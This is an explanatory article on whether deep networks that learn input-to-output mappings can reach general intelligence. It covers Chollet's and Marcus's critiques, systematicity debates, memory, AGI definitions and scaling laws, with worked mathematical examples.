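# Can deep learning that maps inputs to outputs reach general intelligence, or is a different architecture needed?

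## The question and the terms it needs

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers until the function turns its inputs into the outputs its makers want, such as a photograph into the word "cat", a recording into a transcript, or the first half of a sentence into its next word. Deep learning is decades old but became the dominant method in artificial intelligence only after 2012, when deep networks set new records in recognising objects in photographs. It now underlies large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for a machine with intellectual abilities as broad as a person's. Researchers disagree about whether deep learning can produce one.

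The dispute took much of its present form in 2017. That May, the software engineer François Chollet called for a move beyond "straightforward input-to-output mappings" in a Keras Blog post, *The limitations of deep learning*. At the end of the year, the psychologist Gary Marcus concluded in *Deep Learning* that the method must be combined with other techniques to reach AGI. Such critics hold that a function fitted to examples is reliable only near those examples, so general intelligence needs something more, such as symbolic rules or a search over computer programs. Defenders, including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, hold that large networks of the current kind will reach general intelligence as developers enlarge them and train them to reason and use tools. A third group wants a different kind of system that keeps learning after its release, keeps a record of events, and plans with an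 internal model of the world.

### How a network learns a mapping

Marcus used "mapping" to mean the relation a network learns between inputs and outputs. In symbols it is f(x; w), where x is the input and w stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For a network that reads handwritten digits, x is a list of pixel values and the output is one of ten digits. DeepMind's system for playing Atari games mapped pixels to joystick positions.

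Training needs a measure of how wrong the outputs are, which is the loss. For n examples with inputs xᵢ and correct outputs yᵢ, a common choice is the average squared error:

L(w) = (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ)²

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, an algorithm called back-propagation calculates how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly, and each weight then moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, the network f(x; w) = wx has one weight. If w starts at 1 and the only training example is x = 2, y = 6, the output is 2 and the loss is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the loss is 2(wx − y)x = −16. Subtracting 0.1 times the slope from w moves it from 1 to 2.6, which raises the output to 5.2 and lowers the loss to 0.64. A large network adjusts billions of weights at once in the same way.

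The method works only if the slope exists, so a small change in the weights or the input has to make a small change in the output. Chollet thought this was a serious restriction. He wrote on the Keras Blog that each layer applies one simple continuous transformation, and that the whole chain resembles a hand uncrumpling a ball of paper, one movement at a time. He argued that most computer programs are not chains of continuous transformations.

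Training is supervised when people supply the correct outputs, for instance by labelling a million photographs. In self-supervised training, the targets come from the data itself. Language models are first trained this way. The model receives a stretch of existing text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Every position in every text is a training example. To produce text, the model draws a token from its probabilities, adds it to the input and runs again.

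Developers then usually train the model further, partly by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. This changes the mapping the network computes, but it is still a mapping from a text to the next token. The weights normally stay fixed once the model is in use.

### Inside and outside the training data

A small example illustrates the critics' concern. Many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which outputs zero for any negative number and leaves positive numbers unchanged. If a network has one input variable and adds up the outputs of a single layer of these units, its graph is made of straight segments, with at most one bend per unit. Suppose such a network has to learn y = x² from examples with x between 0 and 1.

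Ten equal line segments, joined at points on the curve y = x², fit it between x = 0 and x = 1 with an error of at most 0.0025. The last segment runs from (0.9, 0.81) to (1, 1), so its slope is 1.9. Because there are no examples beyond x = 1 to fit, the line continues at that slope. At x = 3 it gives 1 + 2 × 1.9 = 4.8, but the correct value is 9. Using a hundred segments makes the largest error inside the range a hundred times smaller, but raises the answer at x = 3 only to 4.98. With more segments, that answer approaches 5, because the last segment approaches the curve's tangent at x = 1, which is the line y = 2x − 1.

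Trained networks place the bends less neatly, but the result is much the same. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks on x² between −3 and 3. They report that a ReLU network continues beyond 3 at roughly 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6, where the square is 36. When they kept a network at twelve units and raised the number of examples from 5 to 150, the error inside the range fell about eightfold, while the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data mostly improved the positions of the bends. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that infinitely wide two-layer ReLU networks, trained in infinitely small steps, approach a straight line in every direction away from the origin. In their experiments with ordinary networks, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the predictions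 outside the training range.

Interpolation means answering for inputs between the training examples, such as x = 0.55 here, and extrapolation means answering for inputs beyond them, such as x = 3. "Out-of-distribution" is a broader term for any input that differs systematically from those in training, even when the inputs have no numerical range, such as night-time photographs given to a network trained only on daytime ones. The boundary between interpolation and extrapolation is clear when the input is a single number, but not when it is text. A question may use a sentence nobody has written before and still resemble thousands of training texts. Much of the dispute over language models is about whether a given success was closer to interpolation or extrapolation.

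The parabola example also applies only to some networks and targets. Xu and colleagues found that the same networks extrapolate straight-line functions correctly, provided the training data cover every direction, and that a two-layer network whose units square their input extrapolates x² well. So the failure comes from a mismatch between the target and the functions the network can express exactly. Rocha and colleagues limit the claim of ever-growing error to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation (a step that keeps internal values within bounds). Other networks tend to give a constant output far from their training data. A language model outputs probabilities, which cannot grow without limit. It can still be wrong on unfamiliar inputs, but the parabola example can't be used to estimate how often.

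### Three things called memory

A language model can have three kinds of memory. The first is the knowledge in its weights, such as the capital of France or the grammar of Portuguese, which training puts there and ordinary use does not change. The second is the context window, the text the model can take as input at one time, including the conversation so far and any documents the user has added. A model can learn a new task from a few examples in the window, which researchers call in-context learning, but it loses what it learned when the examples leave the window. The third is a record of events that lasts beyond the session.

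Suppose a user tells an assistant on Monday that the office has moved to Leeds. The assistant can use that fact while the sentence is in its context window. In a new conversation on Tuesday, the assistant no longer has the fact unless some store kept it and some step made it available to the model again. The store might be a file, a database or a change to the model's weights.

Psychologists make a related distinction between semantic memory, for general facts, and episodic memory, for particular events. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list both among the abilities a general system should have. They add that many current systems learn only during training or in context, and that robust behaviour requires learning that lasts.

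How good a system's memory appears depends on which kind is tested. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) scored OpenAI's GPT-5 on ten abilities worth ten points each. It got nine points for general knowledge, four for working memory and none for storing new information over the long term. The researchers regard very long context windows as a workaround, because they take a lot of computation and do not work for tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. The scores describe a model from 2025, but the distinction between kinds of memory also applies to later ones.

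### Three readings of the question

"Can a mapping from inputs to outputs reach general intelligence?" may mean any of these:

- Is a single pass through a trained network enough, with an input going in and an answer coming straight out?
- Is a trained network enough if it also writes out reasoning steps and reads them back, has had reinforcement learning, and can use tools and files?
- Does even that fall short, so that AGI needs a new learning algorithm or a new architecture?

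The difference matters even for the parabola. A network that must give the square of 3 in one pass depends on the curve it has fitted. A language model with a code interpreter can write "3*3" and have the interpreter do the multiplication, although each token the model writes still comes from a fitted mapping.

People who seem to contradict each other have often answered different questions from this list. In 2017, Chollet criticized the single pass. In December 2024, after OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, Chollet wrote in a comment quoted by the programmer Simon Willison on a weblog that language models that generate one answer directly "struggle with novelty". Chollet added that o3 overcomes this by generating and executing its own programs, in the form of written reasoning. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (April 2026), Brockman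 considered the debate over text models settled: "it is going to go to AGI". Brockman was referring to models that reason in steps, write code and operate a computer, so this claim is compatible with Chollet's criticism of the single pass.

Marcus's case is less clear-cut. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs tests of machine reasoning, examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model wrote itself a compact symbolic notation for each game's objects and rules. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found this "extraordinarily" vindicating after nearly a decade of campaigning for symbolic world models, but he left open how robust the ability is and did not accept the result as proof of AGI. If a trained network can write the missing supplement for itself,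 Marcus and OpenAI disagree much less than a decade of argument suggests, though their disagreement remains if designers have to build it in.

A test score can depend on the software around a model, called the harness, as well as on the network itself. Astra scored 62.7% on those games with a harness that carried forward only the notes the model selected. The same network, at the same reasoning setting, scored 98.6% with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system because the parts are hard to separate and people use them together. They concede that, awkwardly, a model then counts as more intelligent when it has better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

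A real disagreement remains. Someone who believes AGI requires weights that keep changing with experience will not accept a folder of notes as a substitute, no matter how well the system scores with it.

### What counts as AGI

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in 1997, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001. It has never had one agreed meaning. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hendrycks and colleagues define it as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. ARC Prize defines it as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

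The same machine can meet one of these definitions and fail another. A system that learned a huge number of skills in training but couldn't learn new ones could meet OpenAI's definition, if most paid work drew on skills it already had. It would fail ARC Prize's definition, which is about acquiring skills. It would also fail the test of Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires a score of 100% for AGI and assigns a tenth of the score to storing new information. Whether AGI needs a new kind of memory therefore depends partly on the definition. But none of the three prescribes an architecture, so a present-day network with the right additions could in principle satisfy any of them.

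Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used several families of AGI definition to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on a full profile of human abilities or on the efficiency of learning, and it could not be judged under the economic definition without data on how much labour the systems had replaced. Because one person chose the definitions and did the scoring, the exercise is more useful as an illustration of the problem than as a measurement of it.

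OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI" technology to Microsoft, and as Willison pointed out, the parties to such an agreement have to know when AGI has arrived. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and Brockman said of GPT-6 Astra, "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the game levels, but declined to call it AGI because the games have fixed rules and closed goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

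## The case that input-to-output mapping is not enough

François Chollet, who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, published the best-known argument against relying on a pure mapping in 2017. He developed it further in a 2019 paper on measuring intelligence and in the 2025 edition of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. Gary Marcus reached a similar conclusion through arguments that date back to a 1980s dispute over whether neural networks could explain human thought. Both want to keep deep learning, which they think does well at perception but must be combined with something else for reasoning.

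### Chollet's geometric argument

A network receives its input as a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with one dimension per number. A greyscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions. Most points in that space represent images that look like television static. Photographs of faces fill only a thin, curved region, which mathematicians call a manifold. Small changes in expression or lighting move a photograph to another point in that region.

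Each layer of the network smoothly bends or stretches the space a little, until the manifold of inputs lines up with the outputs. On the Keras Blog, Chollet inferred that deep learning works only if there is a continuous transformation from inputs to outputs that training can find, and the training examples cover it densely. The network can then handle a new photograph by interpolating between the known points around it on the manifold. This is a broader kind of interpolation than in the parabola example, because two pictures of the same face in different light may differ in almost every pixel and still be neighbours on the manifold that a good network has learned.

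Chollet argued that deep learning cannot learn most programs, because either no network of practical size can do the job or training cannot find the one that can. His standard example is sorting. In *Deep Learning with Python*, he writes that a network can learn to sort five numbers, but that it needs a huge number of examples, still makes occasional mistakes, and has to be retrained from scratch to sort ten. A few lines of ordinary code sort lists of any length. In 2017 he wrote that programming, scientific method and long-term planning were out of reach however much data a developer collected, and one of his examples was a model that turns a product manager's description into working software. Language models now write software from descriptions, so he was wrong about at least some tasks.

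Chollet concluded that deep networks can achieve only local generalisation, the ability to handle inputs close to their training data. People can achieve extreme generalisation, adapting to situations unlike any they have met with little or no new data. His 2019 paper places "broad generalisation" between the two, meaning the ability to handle unforeseen situations within one field. A domestic robot with this ability could make coffee in a kitchen it has never entered.

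He illustrates the contrast with a rocket that has to land on the moon. A network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches, because it has to be trained on a dense sample of launch settings and their results. Engineers use physics to calculate the settings and succeed in one or a few attempts. The difference is real, but the engineers start with more experience. They have Newton's laws, which rest on centuries of other people's observations, while the network starts with random weights. His second example, a network that would need thousands of fatal accidents in traffic before it learned to avoid cars, has the same problem, because children survive partly by learning about cars from adults.

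### The language model as a database

In the 2025 edition of *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet extends the argument to language models. He describes a trained model as an "interpolative database" whose contents stop changing when training ends. It holds facts and millions of small text-processing programs, which the model picked up while learning to predict the next token. A prompt works like an address in the database. If a user asks how to sort a list in Python, in the style of a pirate, the model retrieves the facts about sorting and then a program for changing the style. Asking for a buccaneer instead leads to a nearby address and a slightly different answer. On this view, in-context learning is mostly retrieval too, because the examples in the prompt only help locate a program the model already has.

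One of Chollet's examples involves the trick question, found on many websites, of whether a kilo of steel is heavier than a kilo of feathers. For some months after its release, ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same, apparently because it had memorised the answer to the familiar version. Developers corrected such cases, but Chollet thinks the corrections leave the cause in place.

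The example is good evidence that an early model sometimes retrieved an answer when it should have compared two numbers, but weak evidence that models do nothing else. Chollet also writes that deep learning models cannot recombine what they know at all once training is over. This fits badly with the pirate example, where the model applies one stored program to the result of another. Testing his claim that success depends on how familiar a problem is, and not on how complex it is, requires a measure of familiarity that is independent of success. Without one, any correct answer can count as proof that something similar was in the training data. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles partly to meet this need, by keeping the test tasks from the developers as well as from their systems.

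### Intelligence as efficient learning

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. It rejects skill itself as a measure because a large enough database can do well at any fixed task. For example, nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used general abilities to learn it. A chess program may owe the same skill to rules that its programmers wrote or to millions of practice games. Developers can improve a program's chess in either way without making it better at learning something else.

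In simplified form, the score for one task is:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The system's intelligence is the average of these scores over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much each task matters. Skill is the average result in testing. Chollet measures the other three terms with program lengths. S is the shortest program that solves the task well enough.

- Priors are the share of S that the system's starting state already supplies. If S takes 1,000 bits to write from scratch but only 700 with the help of the starting state, the priors are 0.3.
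- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during training, also as a share of S. Repetition costs a fast learner nothing, because it has already absorbed the content, but it counts against a slow learner that still needs it.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of S that is still missing when one has both the starting state and the shortest program that is perfect on the training examples. It is zero if that program also passes the test.

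Suppose two systems both have priors of 0.3 and reach the same skill on the same task, but the first needs 0.1 of experience and the second needs 0.5. The denominator, priors plus experience, is 0.4 for the first and 0.8 for the second. If generalisation difficulty is equal, the first system scores twice as high.

Chollet explains generalisation difficulty with points on a line. In training, −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if x is greater than 0", but it fails on the test point −0.1, which is also "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, because −0.1 is 0.25 away from the "true" point and 0.65 away from the "false" one. Chollet concludes that to be ready for an uncertain future, a system has to keep information it did not need in the past. But the better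 program is itself a small database that labels each new point by finding the nearest stored one. The definition doesn't penalise a system for storing examples, only for needing a great many of them.

The definition also separates an "intelligent system" from the "skill program" it produces. For a network that plays one video game, the training algorithm is the intelligent system and the trained network is the skill program. The division is less clear for a language model that picks up a task from its prompt, because some of the learning then happens inside the trained network. Chollet calls the division a conceptual device and accepts that a real-world test involves the whole system, which adapts as it goes. Under either division, any of a language model's training text that is relevant to the task belongs in the denominator. It counts as experience if training is part of the learning, and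 as priors if the trained model is the starting point.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task. The ARC puzzles are a practical substitute. Each gives only a few examples and assumes only knowledge that people seem to have from birth, about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. Chollet does not present his definition as the only correct one. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but agrees that efficient learning is a sign of it. The definition also does not favor any architecture, so a deep network that learned from as little data as a person would score as well as a person.

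### Program search guided by a network

In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet argues for a different design on the grounds that deep learning is very good at one kind of abstraction and has almost no capacity for another. The first kind groups things by similarity. For example, someone who has seen many beetles forms a typical picture of each type and compares new beetles with it. The second kind looks for an exact match in structure and can work from only two instances, as when a programmer notices that two pieces of code share the same steps and writes one function to replace both.

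He wants program synthesis to supply it. A synthesis system takes a few input-output pairs and searches for a program that reproduces them. Suppose the pairs are [3, 1, 2] → [3, 2, 1] and [5, 9] → [9, 5]. Reversing the list works for the second pair but not the first. Sorting it in ascending order works for neither. Sorting and then reversing works for both, and will work on a list of any length.

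The search is difficult because there are so many candidate programs. With 20 basic operations, there are 3.2 million programs of five steps and about ten trillion of ten steps. Chollet proposes letting a neural network guide the search, as a programmer's intuition does. If the network could narrow the choice to three plausible operations at each step, only 59,049 ten-step programs would remain. The search would still check each candidate exactly, so a bad guess by the network would waste time but would not lead the search to accept a program that fails the examples.

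The other part of the design is a library of reusable operations. If the system writes "sort, then reverse" for several tasks, it stores the pair as a single operation, which shortens later searches. Chollet imagines all copies of the system sharing one library, so that each problem needs to be solved only once. Some entries would be ordinary algorithms, and others would be neural networks that recognise things. Gradient descent could train the networks but not the whole system, because the choice between programs is discrete and has no gradient. Chollet writes that a system that kept growing this way could count as AGI.

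Parts of this already exist. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, combined a human-written search procedure with networks trained to evaluate positions and moves. The self-growing library is still a plan, and search would get harder as the library grew, because every new routine adds an option at every step. With 1,000 routines, there are already a million possible two-step programs. The guiding network would therefore have to improve as fast as the library grew. Chollet acknowledges that program synthesis has so far produced only very short programs, and he expects work on guided search to grow over 10 to 20 years.

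### Marcus and the missing variables

Marcus concedes, as Chollet did not in 2017, that a deep network with unlimited data could represent any finite mapping, and that there might then be little need for any other technique. But he objects that data are always limited, so a system has to go beyond the examples it has seen, and that deep networks do this badly.

One of Marcus's complaints is that deep learning networks need too much data. He invents the word "schmister" for a sister over 10 but under 21. A person who hears the definition can say at once whether a friend has a schmister. Marcus attributes this to variables, which are placeholders like the x in an equation that let a rule apply to anything. In an experiment he published with colleagues in 1999, seven-month-old infants picked up an abstract rule from two minutes of made-up speech. The networks of 2017 could not learn a concept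 from a verbal definition. Language models can, at least while the definition is in the prompt, so this example no longer separates people from machines.

Critics also argue that what networks learn does not transfer. When researchers at the company Vicarious slightly changed the Atari game Breakout, for instance by moving the paddle to a different height, a system that had learned the original game failed. Marcus also cites an experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested sixteen models on questions about short passages. Adding an irrelevant sentence to each passage lowered the models' average accuracy from 75% to 36%. Both results suggest that the networks had learned something narrower than one would assume from their scores, though the systems were much smaller than current ones.

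Marcus's own 1997 experiment isolates the problem better. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers but showed them only even ones. The networks copied some new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd number, typically giving 14 for 15. In binary, 15 is 1111 and 14 is 1110, so the error is in the last digit.

This happened because gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the input that the weight multiplies. Even numbers end in 0, so the last input was 0 in every training example, and the weights leading from it never moved from their random starting values. The network also learned to make the last output 0 every time. Adding units or layers did not help. A person who had worked out the rule "copy x" would readily apply it to 15.

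The result depends on the design of the network. A network that used the same weights for every digit would have learned to copy the last digit from training on the others. Image networks share weights across positions in a picture, a technique called convolution, and Marcus accepts that this solves the equivalent problem for an object that has moved. He adds that the solution is not general, citing experiments by the researcher Brenden Lake.

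Marcus proposes a hybrid, now often called neurosymbolic AI, in which deep learning would handle perception and a symbolic component would handle inference and abstraction. The equation f = ma shows what he expects from symbols, because it gives the right force for any mass and acceleration, including values no one has tried. He admits that purely symbolic systems have often been brittle. Chollet and Marcus both want explicit, reusable rules, but Chollet expects a search process to discover most of them. Marcus also looks to what infants seem to be born with, such as ways of representing objects, space and time.

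### "John loves Mary"

Marcus traces part of this argument to *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. They were criticising connectionism, the view that networks of simple connected units explain how the mind works. They pointed out that human abilities come in related groups, a property they called systematicity. For example, any English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English by memorising a phrase book would lack systematicity, because they could learn any one entry without the others.

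The traditional explanation is that the mind represents a sentence by combining symbols for its parts. A mind with symbols for John, Mary and loving, and a rule for combining them, can build "Mary loves John" as easily as "John loves Mary". Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the networks of their day did not combine symbols this way. Suppose a network represents "John loves Mary" as three active features: John-as-subject, loves, and Mary-as-object. It would activate six features for "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally". But the same six would stand for "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", since nothing records who goes with which verb. One could add a feature for each combination, such as "John-who-loves-Mary", but the network would need about as many features as the language has sentences.

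Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed that one could build a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, out of a network and run a symbolic language on it, so they did not claim that networks could never produce systematic thought. In that case, they said, the explanation would lie in the symbols, and the network would only be the hardware. The abstract of *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma for connectionists. If their networks cannot explain systematic thought, the theory is inadequate, and if the networks explain it by running a symbolic system, the theory is not an alternative to symbols.

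Connectionists had several replies. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, denied that networks lack structured representations, since many researchers had already built networks with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two other replies. David Chalmers objected that the brain is a neural network, so if no neural network could be systematic, people could not be either. Other philosophers pointed out that symbols do not guarantee systematicity, since a programmer can write rules for a symbolic system that accept "John loves Mary" but reject "Mary loves John". Whether either kind of system is systematic depends on further assumptions about how it works, not on its architecture alone.

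That reply is convincing as philosophy, but it leaves open whether a network will learn to be systematic from ordinary data. In 1994, Robert Hadley set a stricter test, which requires a network to cope with "Mary loves John" even if "Mary" was never the subject of a sentence in training. Researchers disagreed for years about whether any network had passed. In a 2018 study described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, João Loula, Marco Baroni and Brenden Lake trained networks to carry out simple written commands. The networks correctly interpreted "jump around right", which was not in the training data, but did very badly on commands that were longer or shorter than those in training. The review *The Structure of Systematicity in the Brain* (2022) reported dramatic improvements in networks that learn to separate a sentence's structure from its content. Networks now seem to be systematic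 to different degrees, depending on their design and training data.

### Which steps are about representation, training or fact

Chollet and Marcus mix three kinds of claim in their arguments. Some are about what a network can represent with any choice of weights, some are about which weights gradient descent finds, and the rest are factual claims about particular systems.

The claim that most programs have no continuous form is about representation, and sorting is a poor example of it. The ReLU unit, which turns negative numbers into zero, can put two numbers a and b in order:

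larger = b + ReLU(a − b)
smaller = a − ReLU(a − b)

A network can put two numbers in order by computing b + ReLU(a − b), which gives the larger, and a − ReLU(a − b), which gives the smaller. If a is 7 and b is 3, ReLU(4) is 4, and the results are 7 and 3. If a is 3 and b is 7, ReLU(−4) is 0, and the results are again 7 and 3. Nine such comparisons, in a fixed order, will sort any five numbers. A small network can therefore sort five numbers without error, and the difficulty Chollet describes is getting training to find that network. He acknowledges in *Deep Learning with Python* that one can to some extent embed discrete programs in a continuous manifold, just as a polynomial with enough terms can pass through any set of points.

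What a network can represent is still limited, because a network of fixed size does a fixed amount of work in one pass, while sorting ten numbers takes more comparisons than sorting five. Fodor and Pylyshyn made a similar point about memory when they argued that a Turing machine can have more tape without any change to its design, but adding units to a network changes the network. This limit applies to a single pass. Chollet himself notes that recurrent networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly, are slightly less restricted because they run in a loop. A language model that takes its own reasoning as input also runs in a loop. Each pass through the network is a continuous transformation, but the whole process is not, because each token the model outputs is a discrete symbol.

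Marcus's copying experiment shows a failure of training. The right weights existed, but one can prove that gradient descent would not find them for that network and those examples. The proof does not apply to a network with shared weights, or to training data that include a few odd numbers. Whether large language models have similar gaps, and whether they can combine what they know in new ways, are empirical questions. The command-following networks of 2018 could combine what they knew in one new way but not in another, which is evidence against the claim that the method itself rules out all such combination.

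Several of the strongest statements in the 2025 book apply only to the model by itself. Chollet writes that deep learning models cannot "on their own" put together new programs while in use. He exempts models that run Python code from his criticism of models' arithmetic. He says that base language models, which answer without any search or further learning, lack "fluid intelligence", his term for the ability to reason about new problems, but that OpenAI's o3 showed signs of it. He credits test-time adaptation, in which a system searches through reasoning steps or adjusts its weights while it works on a problem. Other passages have no such limit, including the statement that "our models, so far, can only perform local generalization". They are consistent with what he says about o3 only if "models" means networks without these additions.

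Chollet still had two complaints about o3. It failed many tasks that people found very easy, and at the highest setting it used more than $20,000 of computation for each ARC puzzle. He considers that cost a sign of brute force. But his 2019 formula counts only priors and experience, and he mentioned computation there as another kind of efficiency that could be added. A system that started with little relevant knowledge and learned a new task from three examples after an enormous search would therefore do well by the formula but poorly by the standard he applied to o3.

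## The case that scaled-up networks are enough

The large AI companies mostly disagree with Chollet and Marcus. They expect general intelligence to come from networks much like today's, trained with more computation and on more kinds of task. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defended this view in February 2026 in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He has held it since 2017, when he wrote "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". According to that document, clever new methods matter little compared with computing power, plenty of varied data, long training, and a training goal that keeps working at any scale. Such goals include predicting the next token and earning rewards in reinforcement learning.

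Amodei thinks the broad knowledge and skill that training puts into a model's weights, together with in-context learning, "may just be enough" for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He compares in-context learning to a weaker and shorter-lived version of human learning on the job. He did not think the models of early 2026 were AGI.

"Scale is enough" can mean that more parameters (weights) and more text will do, with no change in method, or, more weakly, that the current recipe will do if developers keep improving it. Amodei defends the weaker claim, since his recipe already includes reinforcement learning. So do the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues in the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), where AI agents speed up research and help to find new ways for models to reason and remember. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) also lists larger models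 and new technological paradigms as separate routes, although these are routes from AGI to superintelligence.

The weaker claim is more plausible but harder to test, because almost any addition can count as an improvement to the recipe. It conflicts with the rival positions only if it excludes something, such as hand-built symbolic components or weights that keep changing after release. Anthropic is working on models that learn after release, but Amodei expects to get most of the way to general intelligence without them.

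Models could also improve quickly without reaching general intelligence. The language-model researcher Nathan Lambert expects them to surpass people at some kinds of engineering within a few years. But he argues in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026) that this will make experiments easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature".

### What scaling laws predict

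A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's loss to its size, its data or the computation spent on it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. When data were plentiful, the loss followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

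L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Halving the loss by adding parameters takes about 9,000 times as many. The exponent for computation was 0.050, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation, even when developers allocate it optimally.

Two other results in the study encouraged people who believed in scale. First, the shape of the network hardly mattered. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Second, models trained on web pages had a higher loss on books and Wikipedia, but the gap stayed roughly constant as the models improved. This is some evidence that larger models don't just fit their training data better, though all of these were ordinary kinds of text.

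A pure power law would eventually take the loss to zero, which is impossible because nobody can predict every word of a text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula with a floor to more than 400 models, in the study that produced the model Chinchilla. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected formula, for N parameters and D tokens of training text, is:

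L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data would take about a hundred times the computation, and its loss would be about 1.89. The typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct next token would rise from 13.9% to 15.2%.

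The gain from a hundredfold increase looks small because even the floor of 1.82 corresponds to only 16.2%. The larger model has removed more than half of the loss that any model of this kind could remove. How much remains is uncertain, because the larger model is only 0.07 above the floor, which has a standard error of 0.03. The general picture is fairly secure, because *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the main results hold under three different ways of counting parameters.

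These formulas predict loss, and nobody can tell from a loss of 1.89 whether a model can prove theorems or plan a journey. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the others, performance fluctuated, showed no trend, got worse with scale or jumped suddenly. Small changes in the set-up also affected the results. On one test of common sense, performance rose and fell as the loss improved in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used a different number of answer choices.

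Some jumps come from how a test is scored. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and one mistake ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves 11% of such problems. At 90% per step it solves 35%, and at 99% it solves 90%. Gradual improvement on each step therefore looks like a sudden new ability. Lourie and colleagues note that using a different measure removes the jump for some tasks but not all.

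Loss is still a useful guide to overall ability when the models being compared were trained on the same data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that loss then tracks capability across different model sizes and architectures.

Chollet doubts that this is the kind of capability that matters. In *Deep Learning with Python*, he argues that the tests used to support claims for scale mostly reward memorisation, as university exams do, so a model that holds more facts does better. Loss alone cannot show whether he is right, because it falls both when a model learns an obscure date and when it learns a general rule. Chollet also writes that models four or five orders of magnitude larger than those of 2017 had made no progress in dealing with novelty. That claim is about particular tests, and supporting it requires results from tests where memorised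 answers don't help.

### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes the historical argument for scale in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that take advantage of computation work best "by a large margin". Researchers tend to build their own knowledge of a problem into their systems because that helps within the span of one project. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and simpler methods that can use more of it eventually overtake the hand-built ones. For example, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years putting human understanding of chess into their programs.

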